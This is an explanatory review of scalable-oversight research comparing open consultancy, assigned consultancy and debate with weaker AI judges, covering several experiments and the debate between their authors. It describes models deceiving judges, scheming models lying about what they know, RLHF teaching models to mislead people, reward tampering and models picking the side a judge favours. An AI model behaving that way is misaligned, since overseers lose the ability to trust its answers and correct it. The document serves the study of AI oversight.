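# Open consultancy and the acceptance of wrong answers by weak AI judges

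## Consultancy, debate and the first experiments with assigned answers

When a strong AI model picks an answer to a question and argues for it to a weaker model, the weaker model tends to accept the answer whether or not it is right. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). They also found that the weaker model catches more of the wrong answers when a second strong model argues the other side.

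Researchers call the first arrangement open consultancy. The strong model is the consultant, and the judge is the weaker model or person who decides which answer is right. The judge's errors matter because the verdict serves as a training signal. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which companies use to train AI models, people score or rank a model's outputs, and training then makes high-scoring kinds of output more common. A judge who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one therefore rewards plausibility. In the experiments of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people approved of a model's outputs more often after such training, though the outputs were not necessarily more correct, and people marked more of the wrong ones as right. Approving a wrong answer also does more harm than rejecting a right one. As Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal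 (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the first mistake teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward.

Supervising a model becomes harder as the model becomes more capable. Julian Michael, a computer scientist at New York University, asked in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, "How do you supervise a system to successfully perform a task that you can't?" Scalable oversight is the search for methods by which a weaker overseer can give accurate feedback to a more capable AI. Such methods are hard to test while people can still check most of what models do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) sets out a design called sandwiching. The experimenters choose a task at which the model does better than ordinary participants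 but worse than experts. The participants work with the model, without expert help, and the experts only mark the result. Later experimenters often replaced the experts with a dataset's answer key and created the gap between model and judge by hiding a text from the judge.

### One expert or two

In an invented example, the judge is asked why a lighthouse keeper puts out the lamp in a short story the judge has not read. Answer A is that he wants to save oil. Answer B, the right one, is that he wants to stop a smugglers' boat from finding the harbour.

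In consultancy, the judge questions a single consultant who has read the story. Suppose the consultant defends A and quotes a line in which the keeper complains about the price of oil. The judge asks whether anything happened at sea that night, and the consultant replies with a quotation about the keeper's debts. Both quotations are accurate, but the judge has to guess what the consultant has left out. The lack of contrary evidence doesn't help the judge, because a consultant defending the right answer would have none to present.

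In debate, the judge hears two equally able experts who have both read the story. The first defends A with the line about oil. The second defends B, quotes the passage in which a boat without lights turns back to sea, and adds that a supply ship had filled the oil tank that morning. The judge no longer has to think of the right question and only has to weigh two cases that a well-informed opponent has attacked. The judge can still choose the wrong answer, for example if the debater for B overlooks the boat or if the judge prefers the better-written case.

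In assigned consultancy, the experimenters choose the consultant's answer, and half the time they choose a wrong one. In open consultancy, the consultant defends the answer it would itself give. The early experiments all used assigned answers. A single expert is still a common baseline for debate, for instance in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

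### The hope behind debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate. Two agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge then picks the winner. The game is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in debate is harder than refuting a lie. If so, an agent that lies should lose to an equally able opponent, and each agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that might hold in some settings and fail in others.

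Their example is a choice of holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge might have settled on Bali after the second statement and on Alaska after the third, each time because it lacked a fact that one of the debaters knew. The possible arguments about the trip form an enormous tree, and the judge sees only one branch. But each side chose its best available reply at every fork, so that branch is evidence about the whole tree.

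The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them. In this model, the human judge is replaced by an algorithm H whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q. Working alone, H can settle the problems in the class P. If one adviser supplies a supporting argument x, H only has to check it, and can settle problems in the class NP, where the answer is yes when H(q, x) accepts for some x. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the first debater wins only with an x that survives every possible y. Each further turn adds another "for some" or "for every" condition. With polynomially many turns and perfect play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most researchers believe is much larger.

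Counting prime numbers shows how debate can let a weak judge settle a question it couldn't answer alone. Alice states how many primes there are below some huge number, and gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two counts is also false, and Bob points to it. Alice must then split that half in two and give a count for each part, and Bob points again. They repeat this until they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime to find out who lied.

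Irving and colleagues presented all this as an analogy, since real models do not play perfectly and people are not algorithms. Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits and a judge program that saw only a few pixels of each. When two agents arguing for different digits chose six pixels between them, the program identified the right digit 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% without the debate. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. The agents could choose which pixels to show but could not fake any, a guarantee that verbal arguments lack.

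### People in both roles

The first success with language came from a study in which people played the experts. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, recruited 19 participants at New York University, 12 of them undergraduates on its debate team. The questions came from QuALITY, a dataset of hard reading-comprehension questions about long texts, and concerned science-fiction stories that the judges could not see. Each question had two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. In earlier trials on the same dataset, one or two turns of debate had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. Those judges could skim the text but could not question the debaters.

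In the new study, a debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine. A consultant had twice the allowance, so the judge could receive as much material per round from one consultant as from two debaters. The judge asked questions, stated a probability for each answer, and decided when to stop.

Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and in 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Consultants with the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges' scores rose with the probability they gave the right answer and fell slightly with each extra round. Consultancy did even worse by this measure, and the average judge in a consultancy would have scored higher by giving each answer 50% at the start.

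Michael and colleagues then examined the sessions that had ended in a wrong verdict. In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debate, the most common problem, found in 46% of the mistakes, was that the debater with the right answer had neglected evidence that would have helped. They predicted that more skilful experts would neglect helpful evidence less often and be better at hiding evidence, so debate would improve as experts did and consultancy would get worse. The sample is small. About a quarter of the 96 consultancies, or roughly 25, ended in a mistake, so the 52% represents about 13 sessions.

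They had one more piece of evidence for the forecast, from trials with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in the expert roles. Human judges scored 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, with no detectable difference between the two. In consultancy, judges were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one, perhaps because its false arguments were clumsy enough to recognize. This fits the idea that consultancy looks safe only while consultants are bad at deception. The comparison with human experts is loose, though, because GPT-4 also quoted far less of the text than they did.

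### Models as experts, and what persuasion did

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) again hid the stories from the judges, but all the experts were language models. Some judges were models and others were people. Experts could include quotations in their arguments, and a program checked each one against the story. If the words matched, ignoring capitals and punctuation, the judge saw the quotation marked as verified. The experimenters told judges to trust only verified quotations. Sessions ran for three rounds and had the same 900-word limit whether there was one expert or two. In the main comparison, the expert was GPT-4-Turbo. It wrote sixteen candidate arguments for each turn, and a scoring model chose the most persuasive. Like the judge, the scoring model had no access to the story.

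With two options, guessing gives 50%. Judge accuracy in early 2024 was as follows:

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed more than half of the gap and consultancy closed little of it. Far stronger models have since replaced these, so the percentages are out of date.

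The more lasting result is that judge accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness by win rate, the share of questions on which the judge picks the answer that an expert defended. They varied persuasiveness by using different models, by sampling more or fewer candidate arguments, and by having models revise their arguments after criticism. Win rate can be measured without knowing the right answers, so a developer could train a model to raise it even on questions that no one can mark.

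Let *a* be the share of right-answer consultancies in which the judge agrees with the consultant, and *b* the same share for wrong-answer consultancies. When the two kinds are equally common, judge accuracy is (*a* + 1 − *b*)/2. Greater persuasiveness can raise both *a* and *b*, and accuracy falls whenever *b* rises more than *a*, as happened in the experiment. If the consultant always persuaded the judge, *a* and *b* would both be 1 and accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing. Khan and colleagues suggested that RLHF had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room for improvement in defending wrong ones. In debate, both sides improved together, and the debater with the right answer benefited more.

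The human judges' mistakes resembled those of the year before. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. In 74% of the consultancies they got wrong, the judges had failed to extract the key evidence, and in 14% they had agreed with the consultant even though it had offered nothing plausible. In 67% of the debates they got wrong, the debater with the right answer had contributed to the mistake by choosing quotations poorly.

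This may not extend far beyond hidden texts. When Khan and colleagues removed the quotations, accuracy fell under both methods, because experts could then invent a version of the story that suited them. In trials on general-knowledge questions, with nothing hidden, a Claude 2 judge did no better after hearing GPT-4 debaters than alone. Elasky and colleagues take the weaker results with visible texts as a sign that some of debate's advantage comes from giving the judge evidence, rather than from better checking of arguments. That seems right, and if so, debate's 22-point lead over consultancy with model judges is a poor guide to tasks where everyone sees the same material.

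### The usually right consultant

Both studies also assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, which gave consultancy the same even odds as debate. In ordinary use, a person reads only the answer the model prefers and decides whether to accept it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, note that this has the structure of consultancy, except that nobody has told the model to defend a falsehood, and it is right on most questions.

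A judge who always agrees with the consultant scores 50% when the consultant's answer is assigned, so the failure is obvious. In open consultancy, the same judge scores as well as the consultant does, which in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues would have been between 71% and 88%, depending on the type of task. The judge then looks competent despite catching no errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that the early studies, because they assigned answers, could not directly test whether merely knowing a capable model's real answer biases the judge towards it.

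The wrong answers may also differ when the model chooses them itself. In 2023, GPT-4 revealed that it was defending wrong answers, but the experimenters had assigned it those answers. A model that chose a wrong answer itself may argue for it in a way that looks sincere, and the judge would lose that clue.

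## What the Google DeepMind experiment found

Kenton and colleagues tested consultancy and debate on a wider range of questions than earlier studies had, and separately examined cases in which the consultant defended its own answer. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave each question one right and one wrong option.

| Type of task | Tasks | Judge's disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY (stories), BoolQ (Wikipedia articles), GPQA with an expert's explanation attached | Cannot see the text |
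| Closed | MMLU (school and college subjects), GSM8KQA (arithmetic problems answered in code), PrOntoQA (artificial logic puzzles), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common falsehoods), GPQA (very hard science) | Less knowledge or skill |
| Multimodal | MMMU (college questions with images) | None |

Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest model in the study, played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Pro 1.5 itself. Gemma 7B was the weakest judge, and GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 judged about equally well. Only Pro 1.5 could read images, so on the multimodal task the judge was as capable as the consultant and debaters.

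Sessions ran for three rounds, with a limit of 150 words a turn. In consultancy, the judge asked the consultant a question between rounds. In debate, the judge only read, and the two debaters wrote at the same time, so neither could answer the other until the next round. A judge could therefore receive up to 900 words from two debaters but only 450 from a consultant, whereas the earlier experiments had kept the amounts equal.

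The difference in length probably mattered little, because cutting the sessions from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy. In a single round, the judge gets no reply to any question and the debaters never rebut each other, so most of what debate contributed here must have come from the judge hearing a case for each answer. This fits poorly with the theory of debate, since Irving and colleagues had hoped that debaters would refute lies. Kenton and colleagues call the result a mildly negative sign, but add that debaters trained for the task might learn to use later rounds better.

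### Results with assigned answers

For every question, the team had Pro 1.5 defend the right answer in one consultancy and the wrong answer in another. Judges were more accurate in debate than in this kind of consultancy on all three types of task. The evidence is weakest for the multimodal task, where Kenton and colleagues call the difference significant in their main text but list it as an exception in an appendix.

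Judges could sometimes easily catch a consultant assigned to argue for a false answer. In one session, Pro 1.5 had to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996. The judge, also Pro 1.5, asked for the names of the program and the player, and for a source. The consultant named a program called Handtalk, gave no opponent or source, and changed the date from 1996 to "the 1990s". The judge took the evasion as a reason to choose the other answer.

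Debate did less well against direct question-answering, in which the judge answers alone. On extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when it answered without the text, but all four did best when they could simply read the text. On closed tasks, the results differed by judge:

- Gemma 7B did better alone than after a debate.
- GPT-3.5 did better after a debate (p = 0.037).
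- Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini Pro 1.5 did better alone.

Kenton and colleagues regard GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges, since Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the arguments and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With those two judges, debate helped slightly or not at all. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, called the lack of positive results on such tasks "a little bit disappointing". Kenton's team concede that assigned consultancy is an easy baseline to beat, because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. They suspect that judges would improve with some training in judging debates, since ordinary training gives models far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates.

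Their reading of 24 failed debates, all on closed tasks with Pro 1.5 as the judge, fits that suspicion. In 11 of the 12 failures on logic puzzles, the judge had made a logical error, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The 12 failures on TruthfulQA had more varied causes. Six involved an ambiguous question that the debater with the wrong answer had interpreted in its own favor. Only two came from poor debating by the side with the right answer, which had been the most common problem in the earlier studies with human judges.

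The team also checked whether more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts, as Khan and colleagues had found. They rated five debaters on a version of the Elo scale from chess, in which a debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ with probability 1/(1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/500)). A debater with a 500-point lead should therefore win ten of every eleven debates. On extractive tasks, higher-rated debaters produced more accurate verdicts. On closed tasks, the ratings and the accuracies were closer together. Every debater did better when defending the right answer than the wrong one, but this advantage did not clearly grow with the debater's skill.

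### Letting the consultant choose

Kenton and colleagues studied open consultancy without running new dialogues. They asked Pro 1.5 each question directly, with the accompanying text if there was one, and recorded its answer. They already had two consultancies for each question and kept the one in which the consultant had defended Pro 1.5's answer. For open debate, they kept every debate and labelled the debater whose side matched Pro 1.5's answer as the protagonist.

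This saved a great deal of computation, but it meant that no consultant in the experiment chose its own answer. Each consultant was told that its answer had been assigned and that winning mattered more than "absolute honesty". The judge was told that the consultant might be arguing for either the correct or the incorrect answer. The experiment therefore could not show whether judges trust a model more when they know it is giving its own view, or whether a model argues differently for an answer it has chosen.

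Pro 1.5 preferred the right answer on 88% of extractive questions, 84% of closed questions and 71% of multimodal questions. Judges in open consultancy usually accepted its answer, so their accuracy was high when it was right and low when it was wrong. Open debate narrowed this gap, because judges did slightly worse than in consultancy when the protagonist was right and much better when it was wrong.

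The comparison on wrong answers uses fewer questions than the study's size suggests. Three extractive tasks of 128 questions each make 384, and Pro 1.5 was wrong on 12% of them, or about 46. The same calculation gives about 102 questions for the closed tasks and 37 for the multimodal one. Using four judges produces more verdicts on the same questions.

Kenton and colleagues write that the judge in consultancy is "equally convinced" whether the consultant is right or wrong. Judge accuracy can obscure this. Suppose a judge accepts the consultant's answer 90% of the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Its accuracy is then 90% when the consultant is right and 10% when the consultant is wrong, even though it behaves the same way in both cases. Michael noted a similar problem in the study by Khan's team, in which the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

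Such a verdict is nearly useless for training a model to give correct answers. If the consultant is wrong on 16% of questions and the judge accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, then 16% of the rewarded answers are wrong, the same share as if nobody had judged them. Training on the verdict can still do harm. If a model gives a particular wrong answer seven times out of ten and is rewarded nearly every time, it will learn to give that answer more often. Kenton's team warn that consultancy with a weak judge could amplify a model's mistakes in this way.

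### The error in the first version

The first version of the paper, dated 5 July 2024, contained a mistake in the open results. Three days later, Kenton and colleagues posted a summary on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety. Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy earlier that year, commented that it was odd for weak judges in open consultancy to score only about as well on closed tasks as they did alone. Pro 1.5 knew more of the answers than the judges did, so they would have scored higher by agreeing with it every time.

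After the comment, the team checked the code that selected the consultancies and found that it had used the judge's direct answers instead of the consultant's. A session with GPT-3.5 as judge therefore counted as open consultancy if Pro 1.5 was defending the answer GPT-3.5 had already given on its own. A stronger model's arguments for that answer were unlikely to change it, which would explain why accuracy stayed near the judge's unaided level. The mistake made no difference when Pro 1.5 was the judge, because the judge and the consultant were the same model.

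Kenton and colleagues submitted a revised version on 12 July. Correcting the selection raised the weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy to roughly the level of Pro 1.5 answering directly, which put it above their accuracy in open debate. The protagonist's win rate in debate rose slightly. Accuracy in open debate stayed the same, because changing which debater counts as the protagonist does not alter any verdict. For the same reason, open debate always has practically the same overall accuracy as ordinary debate.

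The correction therefore made consultancy look better overall. In the version published at the NeurIPS conference, open consultancy gives higher accuracy than open debate on extractive tasks, and also on closed tasks when the judge is weaker than the consultant. For the strongest judge, the two are about equal on closed and multimodal tasks. Even after the correction, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy.

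### Higher accuracy with more errors rewarded

The two results are compatible because judge accuracy depends on how often the consultant is right. Let *a* be the share of questions on which the consultant is right, *r* the judge's accuracy on those questions, and *e* the judge's accuracy on the rest. Then

accuracy = *a*·*r* + (1 − *a*)·*e*.

The share of all questions on which the judge rewards a wrong answer is (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*). The same formulas apply to debate, with the protagonist in place of the consultant.

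The table varies *a* and keeps the other values fixed at *r* = 0.95 and *e* = 0.15 for consultancy, and *r* = 0.80 and *e* = 0.45 for debate. These four values are invented for illustration. An *a* of 50% corresponds to assigned answers, and 84% is the real figure for Pro 1.5 on closed tasks.

| Consultant or protagonist right | Accuracy: consultancy | Accuracy: debate | Wrong answers rewarded: consultancy | Wrong answers rewarded: debate |
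|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55.0% | 62.5% | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| 66.7% | 68.3% | 68.3% | 28.3% | 18.3% |
| 84% | 82.2% | 74.4% | 13.6% | 8.8% |

The judge behaves the same way in every row, but debate leads by 7.5 points in the top row and trails by 7.8 in the bottom row. At 84%, there are 5.25 right answers for every wrong one, so each point that debate takes off *r* lowers accuracy as much as adding 5.25 points to *e* raises it. A method can therefore become much better at catching errors and still be less accurate overall. Debate nevertheless rewards fewer wrong answers in every row.

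In the bottom row, the judge refuses a right answer on 16.8% of questions in debate and 4.2% in consultancy. Compared with consultancy, debate therefore prevents 4.8 wrong rewards per hundred questions but withholds 12.6 more deserved ones. With these numbers, debate is the better choice only if rewarding a wrong answer does more than about 2.6 times as much harm as refusing a right one. Elasky and colleagues give a reason to think that rewarding a wrong answer is worse, but the experiment by Kenton's team doesn't measure how much worse.

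In the experiment, the opponent must have helped the judge to tell right answers from wrong ones, because *r* fell a little and *e* rose a lot. If the opponent had only made the judge more likely to reject any answer, the rejection rates for right and wrong answers would have risen equally, and *r* would have fallen by as many points as *e* rose. On closed tasks, however, the judge may only have regained the ability it would have had without any advice.

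Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the rule that the second debater must always oppose the protagonist. When the protagonist is right, the judge therefore always hears a case for a wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues propose, but did not test, a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may defend the same one. They think this could raise accuracy further.

### Harder questions and untrained models

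Judges caught fewer wrong answers in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, while their accuracy on right answers was similar in both. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is because the wrong answers in open consultancy came up on harder questions. An assigned consultant has to defend wrong answers to easy and hard questions alike, and the judge may already know the right answer to the easy ones. When the consultant chooses, wrong answers come up only on questions that were too hard for Pro 1.5, and a weaker judge would probably get many of those wrong without any persuasion. The difference could therefore arise even if a model is no more convincing when it believes its own mistake.

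The low accuracy on wrong answers could therefore reflect the difficulty of the questions as well as the persuasiveness of the consultant. Separating the two would require knowing the judge's accuracy on the same questions when it works alone. But difficulty cannot explain the advantage of debate over open consultancy. Pro 1.5's direct answers determined both the consultant's side and the protagonist's, so the two methods involved the same wrong answers to the same questions.

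A larger limitation is that Kenton and colleagues trained none of the models on the judges' verdicts. They prompted existing models to play the roles and measured the verdicts. The warning about amplified mistakes is therefore inferred from what the judge would have rewarded, not from observing a model become more wrong. Training could also change the arguments. A consultant rewarded for convincing the judge might learn tricks that Pro 1.5 never tried, and a debater might learn to expose them. The theoretical guarantees for debate apply only to debaters that have finished such training. The judges were also all language models, and the experts were far from superhuman, so the study provides little evidence about whether people could follow the arguments of a much more capable system.

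Finally, the experts had all been through RLHF that encouraged honesty, among other things, and this may have made them worse at defending answers they believed to be false. In the open comparison, this would handicap only the protagonist's opponent. The consultant and the protagonist always defended the answer that Pro 1.5 preferred, while the opponent always defended the answer Pro 1.5 had rejected, even when that answer was correct. An opponent without this training might have caught more of the protagonist's errors, but might also have persuaded the judge to reject more right answers.

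## Whether the result counts in favour of debate

The people who disagree about this experiment mostly accept its numbers but want different things from a judge. Kenton and colleagues wanted a reward to train on. Fabien Roger, who had proposed open consultancy, wanted a way to find out what an untrustworthy model believes. Julian Michael wanted to measure how much the supervision itself adds.

### Catching errors in training

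Kenton and colleagues think the most important factor in training is probably whether the weak judge notices when the stronger model is wrong. Judges noticed more often in debate, so they consider debate the more promising method, even though it also led judges to reject more right answers. They also worry that missed errors could lead to worse behaviour. They cite Denison and colleagues (2024), who found that models that had learned to exploit a flawed reward in simple ways, such as telling people what they wanted to hear, could go on to tamper with the reward itself.

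The way reward training works supports this view. Suppose a model sometimes answers a question correctly and sometimes incorrectly, and is rewarded whenever the judge accepts its answer. Training moves the model towards the right answer only if the judge accepts that answer more often than the wrong one. If the judge accepts right answers with probability *r* and wrong ones with probability *w*, the strength of the push depends on the gap *r* − *w*. In the earlier invented example of the trade-off, the gap is 0.95 − 0.85 = 0.10 for consultancy and 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25 for debate. Debate would therefore push the model towards right answers two and a half times as strongly, even where its overall accuracy is lower.

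A weakness of this argument is that those acceptance rates are averages over many questions, whereas training compares different answers to the same question. On questions where the wrong answer is easier to defend, the gap is negative and training makes the model worse, even if the average is good.

Kenton's team used persuasiveness as a stand-in for training in two ways. First, they compared weaker and stronger debaters and found that the more persuasive ones tended to produce slightly more accurate verdicts, a weakly positive sign for debate. Second, they had Pro 1.5 write four versions of each debate turn and submit the most persuasive one. This seemed to make the debater more persuasive but did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy, which the team calls a mildly negative sign for debate as a training method. They describe their results as a whole as only weakly promising.

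### Drawing out what a model believes

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, started from a different problem. A model may know more than the people using it, and it may be scheming, which means hiding aims of its own while appearing to cooperate. The people want its answer to a yes-or-no question that they cannot check. Roger proposed training the model as follows:

1. The model picks an answer.
2. It writes a justification for that answer.
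3. A judge without expert knowledge estimates how likely the answer is to be right, and the model receives this estimate as its reward.

After training with open consultancy, people ask the model new questions and take its choice as the final answer, so the judge no longer has a role. In assigned consultancy, the model argues for a randomly assigned side both in training and in use, and people follow the judge's verdict.

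The experiment by Kenton and colleagues involved no training and used the judge's verdict as its result. Roger commented in July 2024 that the failure on wrong answers was unsurprising, because Roger saw open consultancy as a way to extract a model's beliefs, not to catch its honest mistakes. The team replied that they had scored the verdict because it is the feedback a consultant would receive in training. Roger agreed that the verdict was a closer measure of training's effects than the consultant's own accuracy, though still an inexact one.

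Roger is right that the result does not refute the proposal. But it shows that the proposal leaves much unsolved, since a consultant trained this way would at best report its beliefs, including the false ones.

Even that much depends on the judge finding the best case for the right answer more convincing than the best case for the wrong one. On questions where this holds, a consultant that knows how convincing the judge finds each case and wants the highest reward will argue for the right answer. A scheming consultant gains nothing by lying on such questions, because the lie earns less. Roger points out that assigned consultancy needs the same condition to do better than chance. To be reliably right, it also needs a judge who knows how convincing a correct case ought to sound.

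If the two cases are equally convincing, a scheming consultant can give the wrong answer every time without losing any reward, while assigned consultancy would still be right half the time. Roger responds that anyone who knew this about a question should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. The post originally called open consultancy "always" more effective than assigned consultancy, a wording preserved in an early audio version, but Roger later changed this to "usually".

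### The noisy judge

Roger also argued that open consultancy can beat debate, using three toy models. The main one concerns a judge whose opinion is mostly noise:

- The convincingness of the case for the right answer follows a normal distribution with mean *ε* and standard deviation *σ*.
- The convincingness of the case for the wrong answer has mean −*ε* and the same standard deviation.
- The noise is much larger than the real difference, so *ε* is much smaller than *σ*.
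- The noise in one case is independent of the noise in the other, and the expert cannot predict either.
- Hearing the two cases side by side does not change how convincing each one is.

In debate, the judge picks the right answer when the case for it scores higher. The difference between the two scores has mean 2*ε* and standard deviation √2·*σ*, so the judge is right with probability Φ(√2·*ε*/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If *ε* is a tenth of *σ*, this is about 56%. In open consultancy, the expert must choose a side before the noise is known. Arguing for the truth earns *ε* on average and arguing for the falsehood earns −*ε*, so a fully trained consultant chooses the truth 100% of the time, even though the judge who trained it can barely tell the two sides apart.

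The second model illustrates the same point with a judge who reads only Spanish. The expert has to support its answer with quotations, and few of them are in Spanish. If 2% are, a debate judge decides those cases correctly and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of 51%. A consultant that doesn't know which quotations the judge can read does best by always defending the right answer, in case the quotation is one of the 2%.

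In the third model, the expert has to do a long calculation to find the answer. A debater with an assigned side has little reason to do the calculation openly, because the result will support the opponent half the time. A consultant that may choose its side can do the calculation first and then defend the answer it gets.

Michael replied beneath the post that debate would have the same advantages if people trained models on its verdicts. The reward for winning would shape which answer the model chose to defend, so the noise would average out over many debates. The model could also reason before choosing. Roger admitted he hadn't considered this and agreed that debate would gain the benefits of open consultancy. The noisy-judge model therefore compares a trained consultant's choice with a single verdict from an untrained debate, and most of the difference comes from the training.

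Roger kept part of the point about calculation. Open reasoning is a good way to produce a case for the right answer but may be a terrible way to produce one for the wrong answer, so the debater on the wrong side would have to invent a justification afterwards. Roger suspected that on some tasks the consultant's reasoning would be so much better evidence than anything the debaters added that "debate" would be an odd name for the result. The post had already suggested two ways to combine the methods. One is to show a debate judge the open consultant's reasoning. The other is to train a model to predict how a debate would end and use its prediction as the answer, which keeps most of the benefit of rebuttal and averages out the judge's noise.

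### Whether the truth is easier to defend alone

Akbir Khan, the first author of the 2024 experiment on persuasive debaters, had given Roger feedback on a draft and still disagreed with the central assumption. Khan saw no reason to think *c*₁ is larger than *c*₂ when the judge hears only one expert. A consultant could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who heard either one alone might accept it. A judge who heard both would have to reject one, and comparing them would help the judge decide which.

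Khan pointed out that in debate, the judge's probabilities for the two sides must add up to 1, whereas in consultancy the judge scores each case separately and both could score 0.9. How convincing an argument is also depends on whether anyone answers it. The noisy-judge model ignores this by assuming that putting the cases side by side changes nothing, but for Khan, that interaction is most of the reason for having a debate. And if the wrong answer is easier to defend, assigned consultancy does better than open consultancy, because a scheming consultant who is free to choose will always defend the wrong answer.

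The Google DeepMind experiment doesn't directly test Roger's condition, which compares two answers to the same question. Its judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong consultants, which seems to support Khan, but the wrong answers belonged to harder questions than the right ones. Experiments with assigned answers come closer to testing the condition, because they have consultants defend wrong answers to both easy and hard questions. When half the consultants are wrong, the gap *r* − *w* is twice the judge's accuracy, minus 1. In the experiment by Khan's team, human judges scored 78%, so they accepted right answers 56 percentage points more often than wrong ones. The model judge scored 54%, a gap of 8 points. On average, the truth was much easier to defend than a lie to human judges, but barely easier to a weak model. These averages can also hide many questions on which the lie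 was more convincing.

Roger read the same experiment more hopefully. Consultants with the right answer remained more convincing even when the experimenters selected harder for persuasive arguments. The difference in win rate shrank, but Roger expected the difference in log odds to grow, and considered log odds the natural scale for a reward. For example, acceptance rates of 80% and 60% are 20 points apart, and their odds (4 to 1 and 1.5 to 1) differ by a factor of about 2.7. Rates of 99% and 95% are only 4 points apart, but their odds (99 to 1 and 19 to 1) differ by a factor of about 5.2. Roger put a 70% probability on trained open consultancy beating both assigned consultancy and debate on the hidden-story questions of QuALITY, and a 50% probability on a version in which the consultant reasons before choosing doing so on the hard science questions of GPQA.

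After Khan's reply, Roger conceded that open consultancy would probably work less well than debate for very capable AIs, especially those that gain little from reasoning first, because the interaction between arguments often matters. Roger also said the post might have overstated the advantage over assigned consultancy. But Roger maintained that nobody knew when or on which tasks the interaction starts to matter, and that experiments would have to settle it. People should also be able to recognize and avoid the kinds of question on which a judge has no useful signal.

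The participants disagreed partly because they had two different fields in mind. Khan thought open consultancy was a better baseline for AI control, the study of how to use models safely even if they are scheming. The danger in AI control is that a model knows the answer and lies about it. In scalable oversight, the judge also lacks the knowledge to follow the subject, so a lone expert can make either side sound right.

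Later evidence on what models choose to argue is mixed. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, as Roger would hope. But when given a description of the judge, the models tended to choose the side it suggested the judge would prefer.

### Supervision and simple trust

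Michael's reply to Roger also defended the consultant who is wrong half the time. Michael wrote that nobody meant to use such a consultant in practice, and that its purpose was to make judge accuracy comparable between methods. A judge who always agrees with this consultant will be right half the time, so any accuracy above 50% must come from the judge's own knowledge or from the exchange.

Michael thought open consultancy should be compared with open debate. In his version of open debate, a model trained through debate gives each answer a probability of winning and defends its favourite against the next most likely one, and the judge may see those probabilities. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the judge in a debate never learned which answer Pro 1.5 preferred. The judge in open consultancy heard only the case for the preferred answer, and could score well by accepting it. The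 higher overall accuracy of open consultancy is therefore weak evidence against debate, because only the judge in open consultancy could benefit from trusting the stronger model.

Roger accepted the half-wrong consultant as a "debugging baseline", useful to researchers who want to make debate work. Someone who wants the best way to use an untrusted expert should still compare debate with the best alternative. Michael expected the open versions to become more interesting once researchers began training models, and could imagine consultancy then catching up with debate.

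Sudhir and colleagues (2025) objected to judge accuracy itself as a measure, because a judge can score well through simple trust. They describe a method called OpenTrust, in which the judge always believes the model. On questions the model usually gets right, OpenTrust can score over 90% with no oversight. Roger had seen a related danger in training the judge alongside the consultant. A judge that learned the consultant was reliable would give it the maximum reward every time, and the consultant would stop learning. Roger's remedy was for the judge to score each argument as if the consultant's side had been chosen at random.

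Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the agent score difference instead. Experimenters run each question twice, with the model defending the true answer in the first run and a false one in the second, and subtract the second score from the first. A positive difference means the method rewards the model for telling the truth.

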